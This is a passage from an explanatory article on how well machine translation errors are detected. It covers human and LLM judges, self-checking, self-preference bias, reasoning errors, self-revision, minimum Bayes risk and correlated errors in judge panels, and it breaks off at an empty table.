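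When annotators disagree that much, even a perfect scorer would look mediocre. It would still agree with each annotator twice as closely as the annotators agree with each other, so a scorer that agrees with people better than they agree with each other may be far from perfect. Averaging ten such annotators' scores would raise the highest achievable agreement from 0.5 to about 0.88, at ten times the cost. It wouldn't help with errors that all the annotators overlook, because a scorer that overlooks them too isn't penalised.

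People also disagree about where the errors are. WMT's 2025 evaluation measured agreement with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), counting the characters each side marked. The best programs scored between 9% and 13%, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. Human annotators scored only 47%.

A later model did much better in a smaller test. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had professionals mark errors in 25 machine-translated test items in each of nine languages. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the marked errors, with an F1 of 0.55. The largest version of xCOMET found 32%, with an F1 of 0.28. These figures imply that about a quarter of GPT-5.2's marks and about three-quarters of xCOMET's were false alarms. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across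 languages, but each language had only one annotator, so some of this variation may come from differences between annotators.

Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that the annotator missed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's annotations with those from RATE, a procedure that uses highly skilled professional translators. The RATE translators found 90% of the errors in WMT's annotations, but WMT's annotations covered only 21% of the errors the RATE translators found. xCOMET and a judge that used GPT-4o covered 81–85% of the errors in WMT's annotations but only 33–44% of those in RATE's.

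The extra errors aren't all serious. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes RATE's lowest severity level as covering negligible or arguable errors, and leaves that level out when converting RATE's marks to MQM. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) points out that the field has no established method for measuring how well a program detects errors. One common method calculates a result for each passage and averages them, so a passage with one error counts as much as a passage with ten. *Beyond Prompts* warns that this can give misleadingly high scores to programs that find few errors.

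### Sorting work for reviewers

A scorer doesn't have to be very good to save reviewers time. A reviewer who read 100 of the 1,000 sentences, picked at random, would see two of the critical errors on average. Using the invented scorer with a threshold of 75, the reviewer would see 14. The reviewer might still miss some of them, but seven times as many chances to catch an error is a large gain from a program that costs almost nothing to run.

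DeepL's *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* describes a tool of this kind. It flags possible problems as minor, major or critical, and the reviewer can jump to each one and edit the translation or dismiss the flag. DeepL uses a separate model for this because LLMs tend to favor their own output. It leaves the decision to the reviewer because many errors arise from missing context, so a second model's correction would also be a guess. In the lease with "bimonthly" rent, for example, a program could flag the word as ambiguous, but only someone who knew the payment schedule could fix it. DeepL sells translation software and gives no figures on how many errors the tool catches.

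Using a score to decide which sentences to review first is much safer than using it to decide which to skip. If the reviewer eventually reads everything, a mistakenly high score only delays a sentence's review. If the reviewer stops after the flagged sentences, the other six critical errors, all among the 900 accepted sentences, reach the public. Reading a random sample of the accepted sentences can show how often errors are missed, but rare errors require large samples. A sample of 100 would contain none of the six about half the time.

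Some translation jobs are too big for people to read all the output. The chip maker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat translated English documents into 22 Indian languages as training text for LLMs, and released 2.44 billion of the translations. For the twelve languages with the most resources, Google's model Gemma 4 translated the documents, judged the results, and rewrote those it had rejected, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). For eight other languages, a specialised model translated and Gemma judged, with a different acceptance threshold for each language and no rewriting.

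The team had native speakers review the translated benchmarks it uses to test models, a much smaller job, because a single wrong word can ruin a question. Thellmann and colleagues found a mathematics problem in which "feet" had become "metres" in Slovenian, making the calculation wrong. In their data, translation errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in models' accuracy. One bad document among the 2.44 billion in the training text does very little harm by comparison. A mistake that Gemma makes consistently and also accepts when judging translations is more dangerous, because it could appear in millions of documents.

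## Can a model find the errors in its own translation?

Many people have a chatbot translate a text and then ask the same model whether the translation is right, as the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat team did with Gemma. People can ask this in several ways, and a model may do well at one and badly at another.

Suppose a model has produced the label *Tome una tableta once al día*. The user could ask how confident it is and get "95%", or ask for a list of errors, a score out of 100 or a better version. A useful list would include the word *once*. A score of 40 would show that something is wrong, but not where. A better version might replace *once* with *una vez*, but the model could do that by rewriting the whole sentence without identifying the error.

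A model's score for a translation can contradict the errors it lists in the same reply. In *MITRA-Swarm*, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, list the errors in English translations of Sanskrit verses and then calculate a score using fixed penalties. The score didn't match the model's own list for 96.4% of the translations, and the average gap was 16 points out of 100. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the mismatches to 79.3%. The team ignored the model's totals and subtracted the penalties themselves.

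### Why an error can hide from the model that made it

Some errors are slips. A current model that left the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence would probably find the error if asked to check, because it would have seen *una vez* many times in training. Other errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge. The older Tencent model, for example, apparently didn't recognise the name Xia Yuyu. The same gap can make a model miss the error when it checks its own work.

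If this is right, self-checking may become less useful as models improve, because they make fewer slips and a larger share of their errors comes from gaps. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar idea, the "Error Depth Hypothesis". It splits self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, locating it and fixing it. In tests on tasks other than translation, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The three models differ in many other ways, so the hypothesis is plausible but far from proven.

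Models can also write a language well and still be poor at spotting mistakes in it. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had linguists write sentences in 30 languages to test points of grammar that English doesn't have, then asked more than 50 models which sentences were correct. The best model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many models that translated competently were close to chance. The models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences. The linguists had kept the items that leading models found hardest, so these scores understate how well models check ordinary text. Letting models reason first reliably improved their translations, but it helped less with spotting errors and made some models worse at it.

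### How much a stated confidence is worth

As a model writes, it gives each word a probability, which is an internal measure of its certainty. These probabilities are a poor guide to translation errors because several words may be correct. After *Tome una*, a model might give *tableta* a probability of 50% and *pastilla* ("pill") 45%. *Tableta* gets only 50% because both words are good, so the figure is no reason to doubt either.

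Asking the model directly should avoid this problem. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested five ways of asking on translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. In one, the model scored each word from 0 to 1. In another, it labelled each word on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The paper compared the answers with errors that WMT's annotators had marked.

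None of the five methods worked well. Their F1 scores for finding the wrong parts of a translation averaged 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the method and the model, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random guessing. The internal probabilities did about as well. The stated and internal measures had little or no correlation with each other, so at least one of them must be measuring something other than the chance of an error.

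Marashian and colleagues also measured calibration. Confidence is well calibrated if 90% of the words given a confidence of 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure sorts words into groups by confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct words in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

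where nᵢ is the number of words in group i and N is the total. Labels in words gave an average error of 0.12 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Numbers did much worse, at 0.26 and 0.24. The errors were mostly on the cautious side, with confidence too low for text that was correct.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to identify its errors. If 97 of every 100 words are correct, a model that reports 97% confidence in every word has a calibration error of zero, but the user can't tell which three words are wrong.

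The two models tested, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, are well behind current ones, which are probably better at finding errors in their own translations. The researchers didn't tell the models that the translations were their own, because that might have biased the answers, so a user who asks "Are you sure?" in the same chat may get a different result.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar and colleagues built the *Last Translation Benchmark* partly because an LLM judge may miss an error for the same reason that the translating model made it. For each text, a person writes down in advance what a translation must get right.

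A contributor enters a text and a correct translation, and a website shows up to ten machine translations of the same text. The contributor looks for errors and writes rules, usually one or two, that would catch them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checks every translation against every rule and answers only "pass" or "fail". The site accepts the example only if the human translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the machine translations do. Another contributor fluent in both languages then checks that the example is fair and that the errors matter. By September 1, 2026, this process had produced 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Most are short texts, averaging 19 words, and a few use images, audio or video.

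The first example in the paper is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for translation into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and implies a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although anyone who shares a men's record is presumably a man. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. The rule for this example is that the translation shouldn't use *sestra* or anything similar, because the nurses are men. A model can check this rule without noticing the clue in "men's", because the check requires only the elementary Czech fact that *sestra* is feminine.

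Another example is the Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. Under the rule, *formaggio* must stay in Italian.

The table gives results for the seven translators that human annotators also rated. "Passed rules" is the share of texts whose translation passed every rule, as checked by Gemma 4. "General score" is the average score out of 100 that Gemma 4 gave the translations when it judged them without rules. The last two columns are the annotators' average scores for a smaller sample of the benchmark's texts.

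| Translator | Passed rules | General score | Annotators, rules hidden | Annotators, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.3 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

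Without the rules, Gemma 4 ranked its own translations first and the human ones fifth. Gemma 4 and the five other LLMs used as general judges all scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones.

Zouhar and colleagues then tested whether LLMs could anticipate the problems on their own. The LLMs passed an average of 7.2% of the examples unaided, though general judges gave these translations 68.5 out of 100, which the judges' instructions define as "good", with only minor inaccuracies. The LLMs passed 12.9% when they first wrote their own rules and used them to translate, and 89.8% when they were given the human rules.

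Many of the rules give away the answer, so the 89.8% is less impressive than it looks. A model told that *babka* means a pastry in this sentence is unlikely to translate it as "grandmother". But the result shows that the models could usually write a correct translation once they knew what to look out for. The 12.9% is better evidence about self-checking. To write a useful rule about *babka*, a model has to know which meaning is right in the sentence and see that it would be easy to get wrong. A model that could do both would probably have translated the word correctly in the first place. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning involved in writing rules.

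Automatic scores didn't reliably detect the improvement either. A reference-free version of MetricX scored the translations made with human rules slightly lower (79.7) than the unaided ones (81.7).

These figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary text, because contributors kept only examples that nearly all the models on the site got wrong, and the 911 texts used for the evaluation were among the hardest of those. This selection also filtered out texts where one model made a random slip, since most of the others had to fail too. The benchmark is therefore weighted heavily towards errors caused by gaps in knowledge, which self-checking is least likely to catch. Models are probably better at finding their everyday errors than the 12.9% suggests.

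The models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones would presumably pass more. The latest from OpenAI was GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 34.4% with Gemma 4 checking, and the latest from Anthropic was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 8.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 10.8%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 43.8% suggests rapid progress, though it's also a larger model. Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep adding examples that the latest models fail, so low scores on future versions of the test wouldn't mean translation had stopped improving.

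### Do the rules agree with people?

The contributors who wrote the rules also wrote the human translations, which gave those translations an obvious advantage. To test whether they were better, 22 annotators fluent in both languages scored translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then after seeing them. They ranked the seven translators in the same order both times, with the human first.

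The human lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4.4 points without the rules to 22.7 points with them. The annotators may have overlooked errors until they read the rules, or they may have noticed the errors but thought them minor until then. Zouhar and colleagues favor the explanation that annotators and contributors disagreed about what matters. Both probably happened, in which case the rules partly reflect one contributor's priorities.

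Rankings based on the rules still matched the annotators' ranking closely. Seven translators make 21 pairs, and each of the six LLMs that checked the rules put 20 in the same order as the annotators. The exception was Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which were less than three points apart in the annotators' scores. When the same six LLMs judged without rules, they got about seven of the 21 pairs in the wrong order on average. Automatic metrics got about nine wrong, which isn't much better than guessing.

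Adapting existing rules to a new language may also take less work than writing new ones. Zouhar and colleagues had an LLM adapt 100 examples, including their rules, to five new target languages. Automatic filters removed about half the results. Reviewers found 86.4% of the rules in the remaining examples acceptable, but only 64.1% of the examples as a whole, because one bad rule or a bad translation makes the whole example unacceptable. Some rules made no sense in the new language, such as one about the Hindi word for a mother's brother when the target was German. A company with a leaflet in 30 languages could therefore have an LLM adapt one set of human-written rules, but someone would have to review each version.

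### Do models favor their own translations?

When Gemma 4 put its own work ahead of the human translations, it showed self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges do. Zouhar and colleagues measured this by taking the average rank other LLMs gave a model's translation, subtracting the rank the model gave it, and dividing by the number of models. If a model ranked its translation 3rd out of 20 and the others ranked it 8th on average, its self-preference would be (8 − 3) / 20, or 25%.

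| Judge | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 27.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

Rules considerably reduced self-preference in the five models that had it. They leave less room for taste, since whether a translation contains *sestra* is a matter of fact.

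Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently ranked itself lower than the other judges did, which is hard to reconcile with the average scores in the same paper. Gemini gave its own translations 95.4 out of 100, more than it gave any other translator's, while the other five judges placed them between second and tenth among the 29 models. The self-preference figure comes from separate rankings for each text, which ties could affect substantially, so it is weak evidence that Gemini underrates its own translations.

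The annotators also ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first among the six models they rated, so if Gemini rated itself more highly than the other judges did, it may have been right. This possibility is a problem for any study that uses other models' opinions as the standard.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote test texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored the translations. Every model ranked itself first on average, though Gemini showed no self-preference on Kurdish.

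Part of the advantage came from the texts themselves, since each model did better on its own texts than on the others' even when MetricX scored the translations. The advantage grew when the models also judged the translations, most of all for Claude, from 0.09 to 0.55 of a place in a ranking of three. The researchers chose languages with little training data because all three models got nearly perfect scores on the major ones, which made self-preference difficult to measure. The study therefore provides little evidence about translations in major languages, such as a Spanish medicine label.

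Human judgement is a better standard. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators choose between pairs of translations into Chinese, then gave LLMs the same choices. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 picked translations by earlier versions of themselves more often than the annotators did. These are old models, and their choices were unstable. For English into Chinese, LLM judges changed about a third of their verdicts when the two translations swapped places in the prompt.

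A judge that scores all translations generously can also appear biased toward its own model family. In the Sanskrit study, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a judge from the Gemma family scored the system's translations 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o mini did, and called this self-preference. But Gemma models had produced all the translations, so a judge that was equally generous to every model would have given the same result.

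Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate a judge's leniency from its bias toward its own outputs, on tasks other than translation. They take outputs that a program has found to break a rule and count how often the judge wrongly passes them. They then divide the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5. If it passes 30% of both, the ratio is 1, and the judge is lenient but not biased.

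On simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, most judges clearly favored their own code, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes when judging its own code.

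A gap in knowledge could explain this without favoritism. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code, it may well misunderstand it the same way when judging, and pass the code. It can catch other models' failures more easily because they often come from different misunderstandings. Checking for commas doesn't require understanding the problem, which would explain why the ratios for that check were small.

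Much of models' preference for their own translations may have the same cause. The general judges in the *Last Translation Benchmark* saw only the source and the translation, without the name of the model that produced it. A model might still recognise its own style, but it might also be repeating the mistake it made when translating. If it is repeating the mistake, a rule that supplies the missing knowledge will help, but hiding the translator's name won't help much.

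### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A bilingual reader could check that reasoning for mistakes, and another model could check it for a reader who knows only one language. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, give an example in which this would have worked. When translating "a chick's down" into Spanish, Qwen3-8B chose *plumilla* (a pen nib) in its reasoning instead of *plumón* (soft feathers), and *plumilla* then appeared in the translation.

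Bao and Carpuat had GPT-5.2 look for such errors in the reasoning for 700 translations by each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. GPT-5.2 found at least one uncorrected error in 73% of Qwen's reasoning texts and 80% of Ministral's. Three bilingual annotators per language then checked a sample of its findings for Qwen.

| | English to Urdu | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Translations without a major error | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
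| Reasoning errors GPT-5.2 reported | 189 | 58 |
| Share the annotators confirmed | 93% | 50% |
| Share of confirmed errors that affected the translation | 41% | 84% |

GPT-5.2 was reliable on bad translations but much less reliable on good ones. In Spanish, it sometimes objected to reasonable word choices or applied grammar rules stricter than those native speakers follow. A user with a mostly correct Spanish translation would have to sort through about as many false alarms as real errors.

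Bao and Carpuat found that correcting a model's reasoning often failed to correct its translation. They deleted the faulty step, or put "I'm not sure, but..." in front of it, and had the model translate again from the edited reasoning. This removed 41–60% of the errors with Ministral but fewer than 7% with Qwen, whose written reasoning therefore seems to have had little influence on its translations. Having Qwen redo its reasoning from the faulty step onwards removed 50–63% of the errors, but introduced new problems that made the translations worse overall. The most effective method gave the model reasoning based on a reference translation, which is not available for a new text.

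Larger models may follow their written reasoning more closely. But even in these tests, more than half the confirmed errors in the Urdu reasoning had no visible effect on the translation. This suggests that a translation doesn't always follow the reasoning, so sensible reasoning is weak evidence that a translation is right.

### Asking for a better version

A user can also ask the model to improve its translation without first asking for a list of errors. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) describes two common methods. In Self-Refine, the model writes a draft, improves it three times, then picks the best version and polishes it. In TEaR (Translate, Estimate and Refine), the model lists the draft's errors by type and severity, much as an MQM annotator would, and then corrects them. TEaR therefore depends on the model finding its own errors, while Self-Refine can work by trying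 different wordings.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found almost no benefit from general self-revision in their test on 1,000 Sanskrit verses. It raised the average score from 85.27 to 85.39, a gain smaller than the 0.21 points they treated as noise. They also built a larger system in which one component criticised the translation and another rewrote it. This critique step raised the scores of 24 verses, lowered those of 27 and left 948 unchanged. One likely reason is that the step ran only when the Gemma judge scored a draft below 80. The judge often scored too generously, so drafts whose errors it missed would have skipped the step.

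A component with a narrower task did help. Sanskrit verse often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and this component inferred it from the neighbouring verses. It added 0.44 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Like a verification rule, it specified what kind of problem the model should look for.

Training can also improve self-revision. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a model that was trained to evaluate translations and then used its own analysis to rewrite translations, improving them fairly consistently across languages. Such gains call for some caution because studies of revision often rely on automatic scores. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), another study of revision by LLMs, warns that its translations may contain errors that score well on automatic metrics and that no human has checked.

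Weaker models may have more to gain from revising. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) asked LLMs to translate from English into 54 languages and to produce two to five successive versions of each translation. They scored the results with MetricX, which runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Qwen3-8B averaged 8.1 when asked for a single translation, 7.7 for its first version in a series and 4.7 for its fifth. The much stronger Gemma 4 31B averaged 3.3 for a single translation, 3.5 for the first in a series and 4.1 for the fifth. This fits the idea that better models have fewer easy errors to fix. But the models often stopped before a fifth version, so the later averages come from fewer texts, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

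Every model also moved further from the wording of the source as it revised. By the fifth version, Gemma's translations were freer than those by professional translators. Freer wording often reads better, but on a medicine label it gives the model more chances to change the meaning.

Marmonier and colleagues also gave the LLMs professional translators' drafts to edit. Human editors had changed about half the passages (the paper gives both 42.8% and 52.2%), while the LLMs changed between 87% and 99%. The LLMs were slightly more likely to change passages that the translator had worded freely, and the human editors were slightly more likely to change literal ones. Gemma 4 31B's edits improved the drafts' score slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8 (lower is better), but the Qwen and OLMo models' edits made the scores worse. The scoring compared each text with the human editors' final version, which favored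 leaving the drafts alone, so Gemma's small gain may understate how good its edits were.

Even so, an editor that changes nearly everything is little use as a checker. If it rewrites 95 of 100 passages and ten of those contained errors, a reader who doesn't know the language can't tell which ten needed changing. A short list of proposed corrections, each with a reason, would be more useful, because a bilingual reviewer could accept or reject them one by one. A full rewrite also undoes earlier human checks, because whoever approved the old wording hasn't seen the new one.

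## Does agreement between models show that a translation is right?

A model will have trouble finding mistakes caused by gaps in its own knowledge, so many people check its translations with a different model. If ChatGPT, Claude and DeepL all translate a sentence the same way, it seems unlikely that all three are wrong, though their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

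### Ways of comparing models

The simplest method is to read several translations side by side. One translation of the lease might have *bimensual* ("twice a month") where another has *bimestral* ("every two months"). A bilingual reviewer who saw both would notice that "bimonthly" is ambiguous, which is easy to miss with only one translation.

Side-by-side reading seems to make reviewers more careful. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators mark errors in translated news, first one translation at a time and later in pairs. When both translations contained the same error, the translators' consistency in marking it in both rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese into English and from 45% to 79% for English into German. In the Chinese–English pairs, they also marked more major accuracy errors,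 many of which they had missed when reading one translation at a time. The single readings took place a year earlier, so experience may explain part of the gain, and the study had no answer key to show that the extra errors were real.

A program can also choose between translations. The best-known method, minimum Bayes risk, picks the candidate that is most similar to the others. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne proposed it for machine translation in 2004, and researchers have recently adapted it for LLMs. The candidates can come from several models or from one model asked repeatedly. Each candidate y gets a score:

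score(y) = Σ u(y, y′) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of candidates, the sum covers all the candidates y′ other than y, and u is the similarity between two texts, from 0 to 1. The name comes from treating each of the other candidates as equally likely to be the right translation. The candidate with the highest score then has the lowest expected loss, or "risk".

The table applies this to four translations of "Take one tablet once a day". Similarity here is the number of words two texts share, divided by the length of the longer one.

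| Candidate | Correct? | Score among all four | Score without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tome una tableta una vez al día | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Tome un comprimido una vez al día | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Tomar un comprimido cada día | Yes | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Tome una tableta once al día | No | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The program picks a correct translation when it has all four candidates. Without the second candidate, it picks the label that wrongly prescribes eleven doses a day, even though the other two translations are correct. Those two mean the same thing but use different words, so neither raises the other's score much.

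Agreement is harder to define for translations than for multiple-choice questions, where two models either give the same answer or don't. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) calls simple voting brittle for open-ended text for much the same reason, and measures similarity by combining embeddings with word overlap. But embeddings may rate *una vez* ("once") and *dos veces* ("twice") as close, so this method could count a translation with the wrong dose as agreeing with the right one.

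Another option is to have one model judge another's translation, which avoids a model's bias toward its own output. An example of this bias appears in *DiscoX* (2025), where OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first and human experts ranked them third. Several models can also judge the same translation and vote. Their votes are easy to count because each judge only marks the translation as acceptable or not, however it is worded. The judges can still all be wrong about the same sentence.

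### What a vote is worth

Suppose three checkers each decide whether a sentence is translated correctly, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The majority is then wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single checker.

Now suppose that all three checkers get the same 5% of sentences wrong, for example because those sentences contain a name that none of them recognises. On the other 95% their mistakes are independent, and each checker is still wrong on 10% of all sentences.

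| | Independent mistakes | Shared trap in 5% of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Each checker is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The last row matters most to someone relying on agreement. A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 700 cases when mistakes are independent, but about once in 17 with the shared trap. The user can't tell from the three verdicts which situation applies. Voting removes most random mistakes but not those caused by gaps in knowledge that the checkers share.

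Error correlation measures how far two checkers are wrong on the same items. It is 0 if one checker's mistakes are no guide to the other's, and 1 if they are always wrong together. In the example with the trap it is about 0.47. If n checkers have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors, each with variance σ², gives a variance of σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the panel is effectively smaller by that last factor. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.21 are worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5.

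Adding checkers soon stops helping, because a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent checkers, where ρ is the correlation between the panel's members. That limit is fewer than five checkers at a correlation of 0.21 and fewer than two at 0.56.

### How often models are wrong together

Most measurements of error correlation come from tasks other than translation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042 questions, plus ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

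Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that this also distorts judging, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. It therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself, and it underrates stronger ones by marking their correct answers wrong when it would have made a mistake.

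Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to panels of judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two chatbot replies on 1,133 items, and their average error correlation was 0.21. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time on a smaller set, but their error correlation was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

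Two other studies give similar results, though neither involved judging translations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with labels such as "contradiction". All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.

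| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 10 judges from 5 small models | Better of two replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 leading models | Better of two replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 9 judges | Labelling items | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

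These values don't predict how accurate a vote will be. The three leading models count as only 1.4 judges by this measure, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time, more than any other panel in the study. A panel of 11 strong and weak models counted as 3.8 judges and was right 91.5% of the time. Independence is useful, but a few good judges that make similar mistakes can still be more accurate than a varied panel that includes weaker ones. Voting added little, since the three leading models averaged 92% individually.

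Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of the questions, good judges will all be marked wrong on most of that 3%, and these questions make up a larger share of a better judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed their estimate for the ten-judge panel, but they accept that systematic bias in the labels could distort it.

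Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each permitted answer instead of producing text. The test used essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated, but no translations. On 84 of the errors that Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. With a second model of the same kind as Jev, the figure was 86.5%.

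In many of these cases the human raters had disagreed, so "wrong" may be too strong a word. Even so, a vote among the judges was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise found that averaging five judges reduces random variation but moves the result towards the view the judges share, which people may not hold.

It is unclear how far these results apply to translation. A sentence has far more than four possible translations, so two models that made unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong one. But models do make related mistakes. In the *Last Translation Benchmark*, three systems used *sestra* for the male nurses, so a program that chose the most common translation would have chosen the error. The benchmark collects such cases on purpose, so it doesn't show how common they are.

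### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favor translations by other models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and 9,312 judgements of answers to general requests. They compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. This comparison was needed because Qwen's answers were the best on average, so even an unbiased judge would tend to prefer them. Every judge favored its own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

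Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Text from their own model family was easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the effect by 61%. The models were fairly old, and more than half of their verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places.

The effect looks much smaller on translations. Burkert and colleagues had small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge English sentences that other models had translated into another language and back. Judges scored models from their own developer only 0.025 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, far too little to affect the ranking. Because the judges compared English with English, there was less room for a shared misunderstanding of the other language. The effect might be larger if judges compared the source directly with its translation.

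Choosing a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution and usually costs nothing. But it mainly guards against favoritism, which seems to be a smaller problem than shared errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different developers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models.

### Committees for critical errors

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested voting by having models check English–German translations for critical errors, such as a wrong number, a changed name or a lost "not". They asked each model three times about each translation, with a little randomness in its answers, and took the majority verdict from its three answers.

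The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients. The "single" columns show each model's best result from three ways of prompting it. WMT21 and WMT22 are test sets. SynCED includes deliberately inserted errors, and half of its translations contain an error.

| Model | WMT21 single | WMT21 committee | WMT22 single | WMT22 committee | SynCED single | SynCED committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
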